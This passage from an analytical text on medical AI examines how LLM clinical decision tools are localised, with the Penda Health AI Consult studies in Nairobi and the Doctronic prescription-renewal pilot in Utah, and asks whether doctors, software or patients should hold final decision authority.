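Smaller tests can still catch a serious failure. Suppose a clinic collects 20 confirmed cases and rejects the classifier if it detects 14 or fewer. A classifier with 90% sensitivity would fail this test only about 1% of the time, while one whose sensitivity had dropped to 50% would fail about 98% of the time. At 20% prevalence, the clinic could find its 20 cases among about 100 patients. Twenty cases are too few to distinguish 90% sensitivity from 80%, but enough to detect the effect of the cream.

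### Putting local documents in front of a language model

An LLM can use local information without retraining. The simplest method is prompting, where the developer writes instructions and facts that the model receives with every case. A prompt for a clinic in Vientiane might state that most patients with a suspected brain infection have already taken antibiotics, and list the drugs the pharmacy stocks.

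A national guideline may be too long to include in every prompt. In retrieval, the developer splits the documents into short passages and stores a numerical summary of each passage's meaning. When a case arrives, the software summarizes it in the same way and adds the best-matching passages to the prompt. The clinic can replace an outdated guideline by changing a file.

Both methods are attempts at the context switching that Li and colleagues propose. The Ugandan epilepsy study suggests that prompting can work, because the doctor-written prompt and the rules learned from 50 patients each brought the model closer to local prescriptions.

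Retrieval depends on finding the right passage. If a doctor in London describes an ulcer on the thigh and does not mention that the patient grew up in Kashmir, the search may return pages about varicose veins and diabetes. The collection could contain a page on kangri cancer that never reaches the model. Documents can also lack current information. A formulary does not show whether a drug is in stock this month, and finding out requires a link to the stock records or a call to the pharmacist.

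### Fitting AI Consult to clinics in Nairobi

The most thoroughly tested localised LLM is probably AI Consult, a clinical decision support tool at Penda Health, a private network of clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of Penda's patients see clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma instead of a medical degree and treat patients without a doctor present. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes how Penda built the tool and what happened when half of its clinicians received it. OpenAI funded the study, and several of its employees co-wrote the paper.

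Penda had already tried two simpler systems. The first, introduced in 2019, used decision trees to remind clinicians of treatment guidelines, but covered only a few common conditions. Adherence to those guidelines rose from 40% to over 90% within a year, helped by other quality work at the same time. The second, in early 2024, let clinicians press a button to get comments from an LLM. Penda's reviewers rated 85 of 100 responses as good or outstanding and none as unsafe, but clinicians used the system in only about 60% of visits and often ignored correct advice.

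The 2025 version automatically sends the record so far to OpenAI's GPT-4o when a clinician finishes typing in a field such as the notes, the diagnosis or the prescription. The model returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action. Green means no concern, yellow marks advice that the clinician may open, and red opens a warning that the clinician has to acknowledge. The clinician can then leave the plan unchanged.

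Penda put the local context into the model's prompts. The prompts state that the user is a clinical officer in Nairobi. They instruct the model to follow Kenyan and World Health Organization guidelines and not to criticize a clinician for omitting a test that only a larger hospital can do. One prompt names the drugs that Kenyan clinicians should use first for a urinary tract infection. Another line explains that Zefcolin is a cough syrup, although its name resembles those of the cephalosporin antibiotics. The diagnosis prompt instructs the model to consider local diseases "without over-indexing on tropical diseases", presumably because mentioning Kenya could otherwise lead it to suggest malaria too often.

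Much of the other work was to fit the checks into the routine of a visit. Penda first intended to check each case when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan and found it awkward to take back. Early versions also issued too many red warnings about incomplete histories. The missing details were reasonable to ask about, but collecting them all would have changed the clinics' practice too much, so Penda relaxed the threshold. After clinicians complained, Penda made further changes, including reducing requests for tests that the clinics could not do.

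Localisation was still incomplete when the study ended. In a survey, clinicians asked for the tool to include more locally available drugs and Kenyan guidelines on meningitis, heart attacks and hypertensive emergencies. A clinic that adopts such a tool has to keep making these updates and recheck the prompts whenever it changes the underlying model.

### Nearly 40,000 visits

Korom and colleagues compared 39,849 visits at 15 clinics between January and April 2025. Penda had randomly assigned the tool to about half of the clinicians at each clinic. A panel of 108 physicians, 29 of them from Kenya, rated the records of 5,666 randomly chosen visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. The table covers the main period, from March onwards.

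| Kind of error | Relative reduction with the tool | Visits per error avoided |
|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 32% | 11 |
| Choice of tests | 10% | 28 |
| Diagnosis | 16% | 18 |
| Treatment | 13% | 14 |

These figures imply that the raters found a diagnostic error in roughly 35% of visits without the tool and 29% with it, and a treatment error in roughly 57% and 49%, respectively. The improvement is substantial, but about half of the visits with the tool still had a treatment error by the raters' standard.

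That standard is not very reliable, because two physicians rating the same visit showed only fair agreement on whether it contained an error. They also rated the written record rather than the patient, and clinicians with the tool wrote longer notes. At the end of the study, the median note was about 600 characters with the tool and 490 without it. Some of the apparent improvement may therefore come from clinicians writing down more of what they already did.

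Patients whose clinicians had the tool did not clearly recover more often. In calls about a week after the visit, 3.8% of them said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the other patients, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Fewer than 40% of patients answered the calls. Their reports may also be a poor guide to the quality of care, because patients who had received an inappropriate drug were less likely to seek care elsewhere (7.9%) than those who had received only appropriate drugs (12.3%).

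The tool had little effect in February, when clinicians had it but nobody was coaching them. The reductions in diagnostic and treatment errors were about 6% and 4%, and neither was statistically significant. Penda then appointed champions at each clinic, showed clinicians how often they left red warnings unresolved, and gave them ongoing coaching. The share of visits that ended with an unresolved red warning fell to 20%, while it stayed near 40% among clinicians without the tool, whose visits the software checked silently in the background. Coaching was not the only change, because Penda had also made the software faster and improved the prompts in February. Still, good local instructions evidently achieve little if clinicians don't act on the output.

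### The randomized trial

In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (*Nature Medicine*, 2026), Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues tested whether the tool improved patients' health. They randomized 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics, 52 to the tool and 51 to the same record system without it. The trial included 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, an unplanned transfer to a hospital, a missed diagnosis, a harmful prescription and death. Kenyan family physicians judged each possible failure without knowing which clinicians had the tool.

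Treatment failed in 102 of the 4,693 patients analysed in the AI group (2.2%) and 94 of the 4,654 in the other group (2.0%). But *This AI tool promises a 'second sight of eyes' to clinicians*, a news report from the American broadcaster NPR (WEMU), describes the same data as a 23% decrease in treatment failures.

The raw counts give an odds ratio of about 1.08, or 8% higher odds of failure with the tool. NPR's figure comes from the trial's main analysis, which estimated an adjusted odds ratio of 0.77, or 23% lower odds. That analysis accounted for each patient's clinic and clinical officer. This mattered because the researchers had randomized officers, and the two groups had very different shares of patients at some clinics.

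| Clinic | Patients in the AI group | Patients in the other group |
|---|---|---|
| Zimmerman | 1,088 (23%) | 401 (9%) |
| Umoja 1 | 310 (7%) | 723 (16%) |
| Pipeline | 90 (2%) | 585 (13%) |
| Kawangware | 329 (7%) | 24 (1%) |

A hypothetical example with two clinics shows how such an imbalance can reverse a result. At the first clinic, treatment fails in 4% of patients without the AI tool and 3% with it. At the second, where patients are less ill, it fails in 1% without the tool and 0.8% with it, so the tool helps at both clinics. But if 3,000 of the 4,000 patients treated with the tool attend the first clinic, that group has 90 + 8 = 98 failures, or about 2.5%. If only 1,000 of the 4,000 patients treated without it attend the first clinic, that group has 40 + 30 = 70 failures, or about 1.8%.

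Something like this probably happened in Nairobi, although differences between individual officers may also have contributed. The adjusted figure is therefore the better estimate of the tool's effect, but it is imprecise. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.55 to 1.08, so the data are compatible with anything from a 45% reduction in the odds of failure to an 8% increase. Agweyu and colleagues estimate five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 fewer to one more. Reporting the result as "a 23% decrease" without its confidence interval, or as "no effect", would overstate its certainty.

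The trial was too small to settle the matter because the researchers planned it to detect a halving of the failure rate. Bilal Mateen, a co-author, told NPR that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference.

The tool did improve written decisions. In a review of 2,000 visits, clinicians with the tool had 74% higher odds of a better rating for their diagnosis and 71% higher odds for their treatment plan. Prescribing habits changed less. Clinicians gave antibiotics to 76% of feverish patients with the tool and 79% without it, and treatment of hypertension and malaria did not clearly differ between the groups. Spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 US cents per patient, more than the four cents it cost to run the model, but the four cents excludes the cost of building and maintaining the tool.

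Clinicians often did not follow the advice, which may partly explain the weak effect on patients. The family physicians examined 1,000 outputs with a red warning and judged 92% of them safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 20% of these cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. In 72% of cases, the physicians thought the clinician's response to the advice was unjustified. Penda's regular audits may also have left less to improve than at an ordinary clinic, and many of the patients had infections that would have cleared up under almost any plan.

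### Did the Kenyan context help?

Neither Kenyan study can show whether the Kenyan instructions reduced errors, because neither had a group of clinicians who used the same model without them. Both compared a localised LLM with no LLM. The 16% reduction in diagnostic errors could come mostly from GPT-4o's general medical knowledge, from the local prompts, or from a second check that made clinicians more careful. Korom and colleagues report that clinicians considered localisation important, which is useful evidence about what makes a tool acceptable but does not measure the effect of localisation on errors.

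The published examples suggest that much of the tool's advice drew on general medical knowledge. In one, a clinician prescribed metronidazole for a 17-month-old boy who had watery diarrhoea and no sign of a parasite. The tool advised against the drug, and the clinician withdrew it. Doctors in most countries would have given the same advice. But the warning about Zefcolin would be hard for a model to give without being told what the product was.

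Penda could separate these effects without another large trial. It could run GPT-4o silently on the same records with two prompts, one complete and one without the Kenyan details, and ask Kenyan physicians to rate each piece of advice without knowing which prompt produced it. Each record would serve as its own comparison, so a few hundred visits might be enough to reveal a large difference in the quality of the advice. The test would show which local facts were worth keeping up to date, though not whether patients recovered faster.

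*Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings* (Rutunda, Williams and colleagues, 2026), a study from Rwanda, suggests that general models already contain a good deal of knowledge about local medicine. In the study, 101 community health workers recorded questions in Kinyarwanda, the national language, about typical patients. Five LLMs answered them, as did Rwandan general practitioners and senior nurses. Six senior Rwandan doctors then rated the answers to 506 questions on 11 measures, each on a scale from 1 to 5.

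All five models scored higher than the local clinicians on every measure, including understanding of the local context. Gemini-2 and GPT-4o did best, with averages of about 4.5, and Gemini-2 beat the general practitioners by an average of 0.83 points. Four of the models lost only about 0.15 points when the questions were in Kinyarwanda instead of English. The fifth, Meditron-70B, an open model adapted for medicine, produced unusable answers.

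The clinicians scored low partly because their answers were short. The raters seemed to prefer the models' longer, more structured answers, and marked the clinicians down for leaving out important information. An answer could also score well for local context by mentioning the nearest health centre and the risk of malaria, though nobody checked whether that health centre had the drug. Nobody followed the patients either, so the results measure doctors' opinions of written advice.

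The test also avoided most of the problem of missing information. Rutunda and colleagues trained the health workers to include everything an expert would need, and nurses screened out 1,534 of the 7,143 questions, some because they lacked enough information for a sound answer. Health workers in villages don't have a nurse to screen their questions before a model answers them.

The models' answers cost less than half a US cent each, compared with $3.80 for a nurse's and $5.43 for a general practitioner's, but checking them is expensive. Rutunda and colleagues paid doctors $9.17 per assessment. They calculate that if Rwanda's roughly 60,000 community health workers each asked one question every working day, checking the answers would cost over $13 million a year even at a tenth of that price. In practice, a health service would have to check a sample, which can easily miss a mistake that affects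 only one district.

### Getting the missing fact from the patient

AI Consult can prompt a clinician to question or examine patients, though it cannot talk to them itself. Its largest effect in the 2025 study was on errors in history and examination. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer, told NPR about a four-month-old boy with a fever and a blocked nose. She would have diagnosed a cold and sent him home, but a yellow alert flagged his fast heart rate and suggested checking his heart. She heard a murmur, and a specialist confirmed a heart defect.

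The alert worked because the fast heart rate was already in the record. In three of the 12 safety incidents Penda reviewed during the earlier study, the tool could not have helped because the clinician hadn't entered the necessary detail or the patient had left early. The published prompt for checking treatment also has no instruction to find out whether the patient can afford the drug or is taking it, so the tool could give a green light to a larger dose for a patient like the uninsured man with diabetes.

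An LLM that talks with the patient could ask for the missing context, but in early tests, models did much worse when they had to collect the facts themselves. Johri and colleagues (2025), in *An evaluation framework for clinical use of large language models in patient interaction tasks*, gave GPT-4 cases either as a written summary or as a conversation with a simulated patient. Without a list of answers to choose from, it diagnosed about 49% of cases correctly from the summary and 26% from the conversation. It obtained the full relevant history in only 71% of conversations. *MediQ* (2024) found that just telling models to ask questions made their diagnoses worse. Models did better when they first estimated whether they knew enough to answer, but still worse than models given all the facts at the start.

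Newer models are much better at gathering missing information, at least on difficult diagnoses. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori et al., 2025) turned 304 published cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into a test in which a model starts with a short description and must ask questions or order tests. OpenAI's o3 diagnosed 79% of the cases correctly. Experienced physicians averaged 20%, though they worked without the colleagues, reference works and internet access they would have in practice.

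That result is strong evidence that LLMs can seek information. But the missing facts in these cases were mostly symptoms and test results that pointed to a rare disease, and a second model supplied them whenever the first one asked. A real patient may not know which details matter, or may be embarrassed to admit that he stopped buying his insulin. In *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (2025), Bean and colleagues gave 1,298 British adults written descriptions of an illness and asked them what they would do. The LLMs alone identified a relevant condition in 95% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 35%, no better than people using their usual methods, such as a search engine. Users often left out important details, and the models often failed to ask for them.

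A model also has to choose its questions, because patients will answer only so many. The best question is usually the one most likely to change the decision, and this depends on local averages. At the second hospital in the meningitis example, where the average risk is 20%, doctors with a 10% threshold would treat everyone. Asking about earlier antibiotics would change the treatment of the 400 patients in 1,000 who had taken none. At the training hospital, where the average is 7.5%, doctors would treat nobody, and the same question would change the treatment of only 100. A model with the wrong figures for a place could therefore skip a question worth asking there, so local data remain useful even to a model that can talk to patients.

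The answers create a privacy problem that a formulary does not. Penda removes names and other identifiers before it sends a record to GPT-4o, and tells clinicians not to type them into their notes. Its staff still found possible identifiers in about five of every 10,000 notes, which would be around 20 in a study of this size. Details about a patient's life are harder to remove than a name. In a small town, neighbours could recognize Ms. Davis from a sentence about her depression and her partner's stroke. Software could delete that sentence, but the model would then have no explanation for her rising blood sugar.

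## Who should make the final decision?

A model with good local data can still be wrong about a patient, and so can the doctor who reads its advice. Decision authority is the right to make the final choice when the model and doctor disagree, and responsibility for that choice. Clinicians at the Nairobi clinics could acknowledge a red warning and keep their plan. Utah has begun testing software that may eventually send prescriptions to a pharmacy before any doctor sees them.

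### Four answers

Many doctors believe that a clinician should always decide. In The Indian Express' *As AI enters healthcare, why docs and regulators grapple with safety*, Harsh Mahajan, whose diagnostic chain in India works on AI models, argues that doctors must make the final decision because they sign the report and are responsible for it. Ashok Sharma, who is developing a cancer application at the medical institute AIIMS, would keep a physician involved even if a model were 99% accurate.

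In Straight Arrow News' *Paging Dr. Algorithm*, Daniel Aaron, a physician and legal scholar at the University of Utah, says that a patient who comes in for a renewal may mention a headache or a rash, and the clinician then considers whether the drug is causing it. This is a good reason to trust the clinician, because the patient's record can't include a symptom they haven't mentioned yet. But the argument assumes that the two of them talk and that the doctor follows up on the remark, and doctors often failed to follow up on what Weiner's actors said.

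Another answer is to give authority to whoever has the relevant information and uses it well. Agarwal, Moehring, Rajpurkar and Salz similarly concluded from their experiment with radiologists that, as long as radiologists misjudge how much weight to give the AI, it is usually better to assign each case to either the radiologist or the AI than to have them share it. Job titles can also be a poor guide to who knows most. A nurse who has seen unopened boxes of tablets in a patient's kitchen knows more about that patient's adherence than the consultant does.

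A model may not recognize what information it lacks. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (Sivanathan, Nageswaran and colleagues, 2026) cites a test of 1,000 simulated headache consultations. Models recognized that they could not yet decide in 5.2% of cases when they had a complete history, and in only 13.8% when they had 20% of the information. The deferral score in the Ugandan epilepsy study could have the same weakness, since the answers to five prompts can agree even when every prompt lacks the same fact.

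Matt Pavelle and Adam Oskowitz, the founders of Doctronic, want software to decide alone in narrow tasks that it has been shown to do well. In Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*, Oskowitz calls their system "infinitely safer than a human doctor". The company reported that the system matched physicians' treatment plans in 99.2% of 500 urgent care cases, but agreement with physicians cannot show that the system is safer than they are. A better argument is that developers can test a narrow task thoroughly, and that software will ask the same questions at the end of a long day as at the start.

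A patient may also have the best claim to decide, particularly about cost and adherence. The ethicist Rosalind McDougall argued in *Computer Knows Best?* (2019) that using software to rank treatments by expected survival involves a value judgement that belongs to the patient, who may prefer a shorter life with fewer side effects. In *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015), the UK Supreme Court ruled that doctors must tell patients about significant risks and reasonable alternatives, because patients are entitled to choose between treatments.

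But a patient's preferences cannot determine her diagnosis, and she may not know whether a cheaper drug will protect her kidneys. It therefore works best for her to choose among treatments that a clinician or a well-tested system has judged acceptable.

### Where no doctor is available

In much of the world, patients cannot see a doctor. Vota (2025) argues in *When Does NOT Using AI in LMIC Healthcare Become Unethical?* that the choice in many poorer countries is between AI-assisted care and no care, and that withholding useful software there will become indefensible. A reader, Chris Zielinski, replied that a human should always manage AI because AI cannot take moral or legal responsibility. He then asked how AI would help with staffing if a physician had to be present every time.

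Vota's argument is strongest for tasks that would otherwise not get done. In a randomized trial of 164 young Americans with diabetes, Wolf and colleagues (2024) offered some of them an eye examination by autonomous AI during an ordinary diabetes visit and referred the others to an eye specialist. Within six months, all of the first group had completed an examination, compared with 22% of the others. A specialist might have read the images better, but most of the referred patients did not see one in that time.

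The case for AI is weaker for general medical advice. Vota cites Microsoft's diagnostic system, but it succeeded on *New England Journal of Medicine* cases, where the physicians worked without their usual resources. In Bean and colleagues' experiment, members of the public who consulted LLMs did no better than those who used their ordinary methods. AI can even be worse than nothing. Sivanathan and colleagues describe a hypothetical patient who reports a headache but does not mention that it peaked within seconds, a sign of bleeding around the brain. The software does not ask about this and assigns her to routine follow-up, whereas without it she might have gone to hospital.

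Comparing AI with no care also makes sense only if patients would otherwise go without care. Patients at the Nairobi clinics already saw clinical officers, and a pharmacist in Utah can give an emergency refill of many drugs without the prescriber's approval.

### When an override helps

Suppose a model is right in 90 of 100 cases and wrong in 10, each time because it lacks a fact about the patient or the clinic. A doctor reviews all 100 and corrects 6 of the 10 mistakes. Letting her make the final decision increases the number of correct decisions only if she changes fewer than 6 of the 90 correct answers (about 6.7%) to wrong ones.

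In general, an override helps if

s < c × e ÷ (1 − e),

where e is the share of cases the model gets wrong, c is the share of those mistakes that the doctor corrects, and s is the share of correct answers that she spoils.

| Model's mistakes in 100 cases | Share the doctor corrects | Share of correct answers she can spoil before doing net harm |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60% | 6.7% |
| 10 | 30% | 3.3% |
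| 2 | 60% | 1.2% |
| 20 | 60% | 15% |

A doctor who handles contextual problems roughly 30% of the time, about as well as the internists who saw Weiner's actors, can make only half as many bad overrides before her overrides do more harm than good. She also has to override more selectively as the model improves. Her judgement is most useful where the model often fails, such as in a clinic whose patients differ from those in its training data.

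The rule treats all mistakes as equally harmful. If each contextual error were three times as harmful as a spoiled answer, the doctor in the first row could spoil up to 18 of the 90, or 20%, and still do more good than harm.

Early results from Doctronic allow a rough version of this calculation. The company's software interviews patients who want to renew a prescription and recommends whether to renew it. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of its recommendations to renew. A second physician looked at the case when the first wanted more information, and at least one of the two approved 97% of the renewals.

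Out of 100 recommended renewals, the first physician objected to about 9, and the second would have approved 6 of those. If the second physician was always right, the software was correct 97 times, and the first physician wrongly objected to 6 of those 97 renewals (6.2%). If both kinds of error were equally harmful, correcting the software's 3 mistakes would justify only 3 wrong objections (3.1%). The review would still be worthwhile if an unsafe renewal does more than twice as much harm as a wrong objection, which is plausible because a wrong objection only delays the drug.

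These figures come from a small sample and from Doctronic's own physicians. Both reviewers also worked only from what the software had gathered, so they could not have known about a circumstance it failed to ask about.

### Doctors with and without AI

AI often improves doctors' decisions. In *GPT-4 Assistance for Improvement of Physician Performance on Patient Care Tasks*, Goh and colleagues (2025) randomly gave some of 92 physicians access to GPT-4 while they worked through written cases about managing patients. The physicians with GPT-4 scored 6.5 percentage points higher than those with only their usual resources. GPT-4 alone scored about as well as the physicians who used it, but the physicians had little opportunity to contribute because nobody could question the patient.

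The MASAI trial in Sweden randomized more than 105,000 women to ordinary breast cancer screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to screening in which software scored the images and sent most of them to a single radiologist. Radiologists made the final decisions in both groups. With the software, they found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it, and did 44% fewer readings. Results published in 2026 show no increase in cancers that appeared between screenings (1.55 per 1,000 women with the software and 1.76 without).

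Doctors can also accept bad advice on cases they would have judged correctly alone, which psychologists call automation bias. Qazi and colleagues (2025) tested this with 44 AI-trained physicians in Pakistan. Half saw LLM advice with deliberate errors in three of six cases, and the rest saw advice without those errors. Diagnostic scores averaged 73% in the group shown the errors and 85% in the other group, so training did not fully protect the physicians.

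In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues measured both the benefits and the risks of letting radiologists override AI. They asked 27 radiologists to assign mammograms to standard categories after seeing a suggestion they believed came from AI.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Least | 80% | 20% |
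| Moderate | 81% | 25% |
| Most | 82% | 46% |

The most experienced radiologists corrected 46% of the software's mistakes but changed 18% of its correct suggestions to wrong ones. By the rule above, they would improve on such software only if it was wrong in more than about 28% of cases. For the least experienced radiologists, the threshold is about 50%. The categories are finely graded, so some of the changes to correct suggestions were probably small disagreements, and the radiologists had no information about the women's lives that the software lacked. Still, the result shows how a doctor can correct many mistakes and yet lower overall accuracy.

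Clinicians in ordinary clinics sometimes follow harmful AI advice. Sivanathan and colleagues cite a study of LLM advice at 16 Kenyan clinics in which 7.8% of encounters included a harmful recommendation, usually an unsuitable drug or a missing diagnosis. Clinicians adopted the advice at least partly in 59% of those encounters, or about 4.6% of all encounters, although follow-up found no patients injured by it.

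The opposite mistake, ignoring good advice, may be just as common. Family physicians in the Nairobi trial thought most of the clinicians' responses to red warnings were unjustified. Zameer Brey of the Gates Foundation told The Indian Express about a diagnostic aid that doctors used only 4–6% of the time. Use rose above 60% after another physician spoke to them about errors humans were making.

Encouraging doctors to trust AI more would reduce the number of correct warnings they ignore, but it would also lead them to accept more of its mistakes. Showing them which facts the advice is based on would probably help more. If the screen shows that the model has no information about earlier antibiotics, a doctor knows what to ask and has a specific reason to depart from its prediction.

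A doctor's ability to catch mistakes may also decline with disuse. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find bowel growths during colonoscopy. In examinations without the AI, doctors found adenomas, which can become cancerous, in 28.4% of patients before its introduction and 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so changes in the patients or the workload may have contributed to the drop. If doctors' skills did decline, a hospital cannot assume that its doctors will stay as good at catching the software's mistakes as they were when it was introduced.

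### What makes a doctor's authority real

A doctor needs enough time to reach a different conclusion from the software. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) notes that clinicians in ordinary primary care often approve prescription renewals from a queue with little review of recent tests or changes in the patient's health. Reviewing 200 requests at one minute each takes more than three hours. Calling every patient for five minutes would take nearly 17 hours, so the doctor will mostly approve what is on the screen.

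The reviewer also needs access to the patient. If she sees only the software's summary, she can catch a dangerous dose or a drug interaction, but she will miss the patient's loss of insurance because, like the software, she has no access to the patient.

Doctors must be free to disagree with AI without being punished for it, but the law may discourage them from doing so. Vota describes a randomized study in *NEJM AI* in which participants were 23% more likely to hold a radiologist legally liable for missing an abnormality if AI had detected it. A radiologist who expects this may order a scan that she considers unnecessary. Utah's AI office has tried to remove a similar pressure on companies. It says in its *Frequently Asked Questions* that it writes agreements so that a company gains nothing by sending fewer cases to a doctor.

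If doctors briefly record why they override the software, the clinic can learn from the disagreement. When the reason is that a patient cannot afford the drug, for example, the software can use that fact at the next visit, and the clinic can later check whether similar overrides helped. Without a recorded reason, a reviewer cannot distinguish a good decision based on something the patient said from an arbitrary one. But long forms would discourage doctors from disagreeing, so a clinic should probably require reasons only for consequential decisions.

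Liability matters because a signature can make a person responsible for a decision she had no real chance to change. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. In Utah's pilots, every prescription goes out under a physician's licence, even if no physician has reviewed that patient's case.

The companies carry some of the risk too. They must carry malpractice insurance or set aside their own money to cover claims, and patients keep their usual right to sue. But in May 2026, the state's AI office found that Doctronic had claimed in its terms of service that it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and had limited damages to $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The office proposed deleting the clause and lifting the limit for renewal decisions.

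A fairer rule would hold each party liable for what it controls. The doctor would be liable for ignoring what a patient told her, the developer for the model's failures on the task it had validated, and the clinic for giving the doctor only 30 seconds per case.

### What the rules require

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, which include much diagnostic software. Under Article 14, developers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, stay alert to automation bias, and disregard or reverse an output. Article 26 requires the hospital or other user to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Neither article requires a doctor to approve every result.

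Article 10 concerns local context more directly. Training and testing data must take account of the "geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting" in which a system will be used, as far as the system's purpose requires. A developer selling a tuberculosis classifier in a region where many patients have HIV would have reason to include such patients in its data. But the article governs datasets, so complying with it would not give the system a fact about an individual patient that nobody recorded.

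These duties do not yet apply. A 2026 amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses that the act lists as high-risk, such as emergency triage, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU laws regulate, such as medical devices (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*).

In the United States, a 2016 law exempts some clinical decision support software from regulation as a medical device. To qualify, the software must advise health professionals, must not analyse medical images, and must let the professionals independently review the basis for its advice. In January 2026, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) revised its guidance to say that it generally won't enforce device rules against otherwise exempt software that gives a single recommendation, if only one option is clinically appropriate. An X-ray classifier is still a device because it analyses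 images, while an LLM that explains its advice to a doctor may be exempt. But a doctor can follow every step of an explanation without noticing that it leaves out a relevant fact, such as the patient having lost their job.

The World Health Organization's *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence for Health* (2021) says that humans should remain in control of medical decisions. The guidance is not binding, and WHO applies the principle flexibly. For example, WHO allows software to replace the human reader in tuberculosis screening, where a sputum test follows before diagnosis.

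### Systems that already decide alone

Eye screening is the best-established example of diagnostic software working without a specialist reading the images. In 2018 the FDA authorized IDx-DR, now called LumineticsCore, to detect diabetic damage in photographs of the retina. Clinic staff take the photographs, and the software recommends either seeing a specialist or retesting in a year. In the 900-adult trial that supported the authorization, the software had a sensitivity of 87% and a specificity of 91%.

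This task suits software because the photograph contains most of the necessary information and a referral is a safe response to doubt. But somebody still has to ask whether the patient can reach the specialist. Other companies now sell similar systems, and Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) reports that Medicare has proposed a new payment category that would include them from 2027.

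Prescription renewal in Utah has not reached the same stage. Doctronic's pilot there started with a phase in which a physician had to approve every renewal, although some reports in January 2026 described the software as renewing prescriptions without physicians. Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026), a Hungarian news report from October, says that physicians still had to approve every renewal. The software covers about 190 drugs for long-term conditions and cannot start a treatment or change a dose.

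In the next phase, the software may send renewals directly to the pharmacist. The state originally required 250 reviewed prescriptions in total before that could happen, but now requires 250 within each group of drugs, as well as its own approval. In April the Utah Medical Licensing Board called on the state to suspend the pilot immediately and complained that it had learned of the pilot only after launch. The state refused, but later removed two drugs from the list, including flecainide, which treats abnormal heart rhythms and can itself cause dangerous ones.

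About three months after launch, the office reported in *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* that it had received no reports of serious safety incidents and did not yet have robust evidence of benefits. Doctronic's first term ran to October 2026, and the office had to make a new decision for it to continue beyond that. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that the FDA has signalled it does not plan to intervene.

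In October 2026 Utah added three more pilots, two of which go beyond renewals. In one, software from Expect Fitness drafts exercise plans for women with pelvic floor problems, and physical therapists review the plans at first, according to Holland & Knight. In the other, an app from Nolla Health scores a patient's acne from photographs and selects a cream or gel, which may be the patient's first prescription for acne. According to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026), doctors will check prescriptions for the first 100 patients before they go out and those for the next 400 afterwards. Later they will check a sample of at least 10%.

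To advance, Nolla's app must agree with the reviewing doctors at least 95% of the time and never miss a "hard stop", such as pregnancy, that should block the prescription. But a perfect record on hard stops may be weak evidence if few patients have a hard stop. If the app correctly stopped all 20 unsuitable patients in a trial period, its true miss rate could still be as high as 14%. The app and the doctors who review its record may also both miss a pregnancy that the patient does not mention. The low risk of acne creams is therefore a better reason to allow this experiment than the agreement rate.

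### Reading a scan

A radiologist who reads a chest X-ray may not know that the patient has advanced HIV or had tuberculosis years ago, and the software may lack this information too. The treating clinician can ask about both or order a test, and tell whoever reads the image the result. The radiologist seldom meets the patient, so she cannot claim authority based on knowing the patient's life.

If the radiologist and the software have the same patient history, whichever has proved more accurate on local patients should read the image, or both should if a trial like MASAI shows that the combination works. The treating clinician should decide what happens next. In Maputo, where the software classed the X-rays of many patients with tuberculosis as normal, a clinician who knew that a patient had advanced HIV needed to be free to order another test whatever the software reported. The radiologist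 who signs the report is usually legally responsible for a misreading, but if software reports alone, its developer should accept that responsibility.

### Choosing a drug the patient can afford

For the man with diabetes who lost his insurance, the missing fact is how much he can pay each month. He knows this, and a pharmacist can look up drug prices. A doctor or a well-tested model can then identify the affordable drugs that are safe for him and likely to control his blood sugar.

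The patient should make the final choice of drug. If he could buy the strongest drug only every other month, a cheaper and slightly weaker one that he could afford all year would probably protect him better. He might still choose the expensive one because he expects to have insurance again next month, information that neither the doctor nor the model would have unless someone asked him.

The patient should make the final decision because a bad choice would harm their health and finances. The doctor is responsible for telling them about the alternatives. But the doctor can refuse to prescribe an unsafe drug, even if it is cheap, and a patient whose mind is failing may need a relative or carer to help decide.

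### Renewing a prescription

The facts needed to renew a prescription are held in different places. The patient knows whether she takes the tablets and has side effects, a laboratory has to measure her kidney function, and another hospital may have stopped the drug last week. According to the policy memorandum, a pharmacy's dispensing record lacks recent test results, blood pressure readings, new diagnoses and doctors' concerns about adherence.

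Doctronic's chatbot can fill some of these gaps because it asks about adherence, side effects and changes in health, according to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*. For a low-risk drug that needs no blood tests, software that asks these questions could make a better decision than a doctor who approves renewals from a queue. The software should hand the case to a doctor if the patient reports a new symptom or gives answers that conflict with the record.

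A doctor with current test results should decide whether to refill a blood thinner such as apixaban, because a conversation with the patient is not enough. The state's AI office proposed that the software screen for signs of bleeding before each refill, and that a physician see the patient after about 90 days and check her kidney function.

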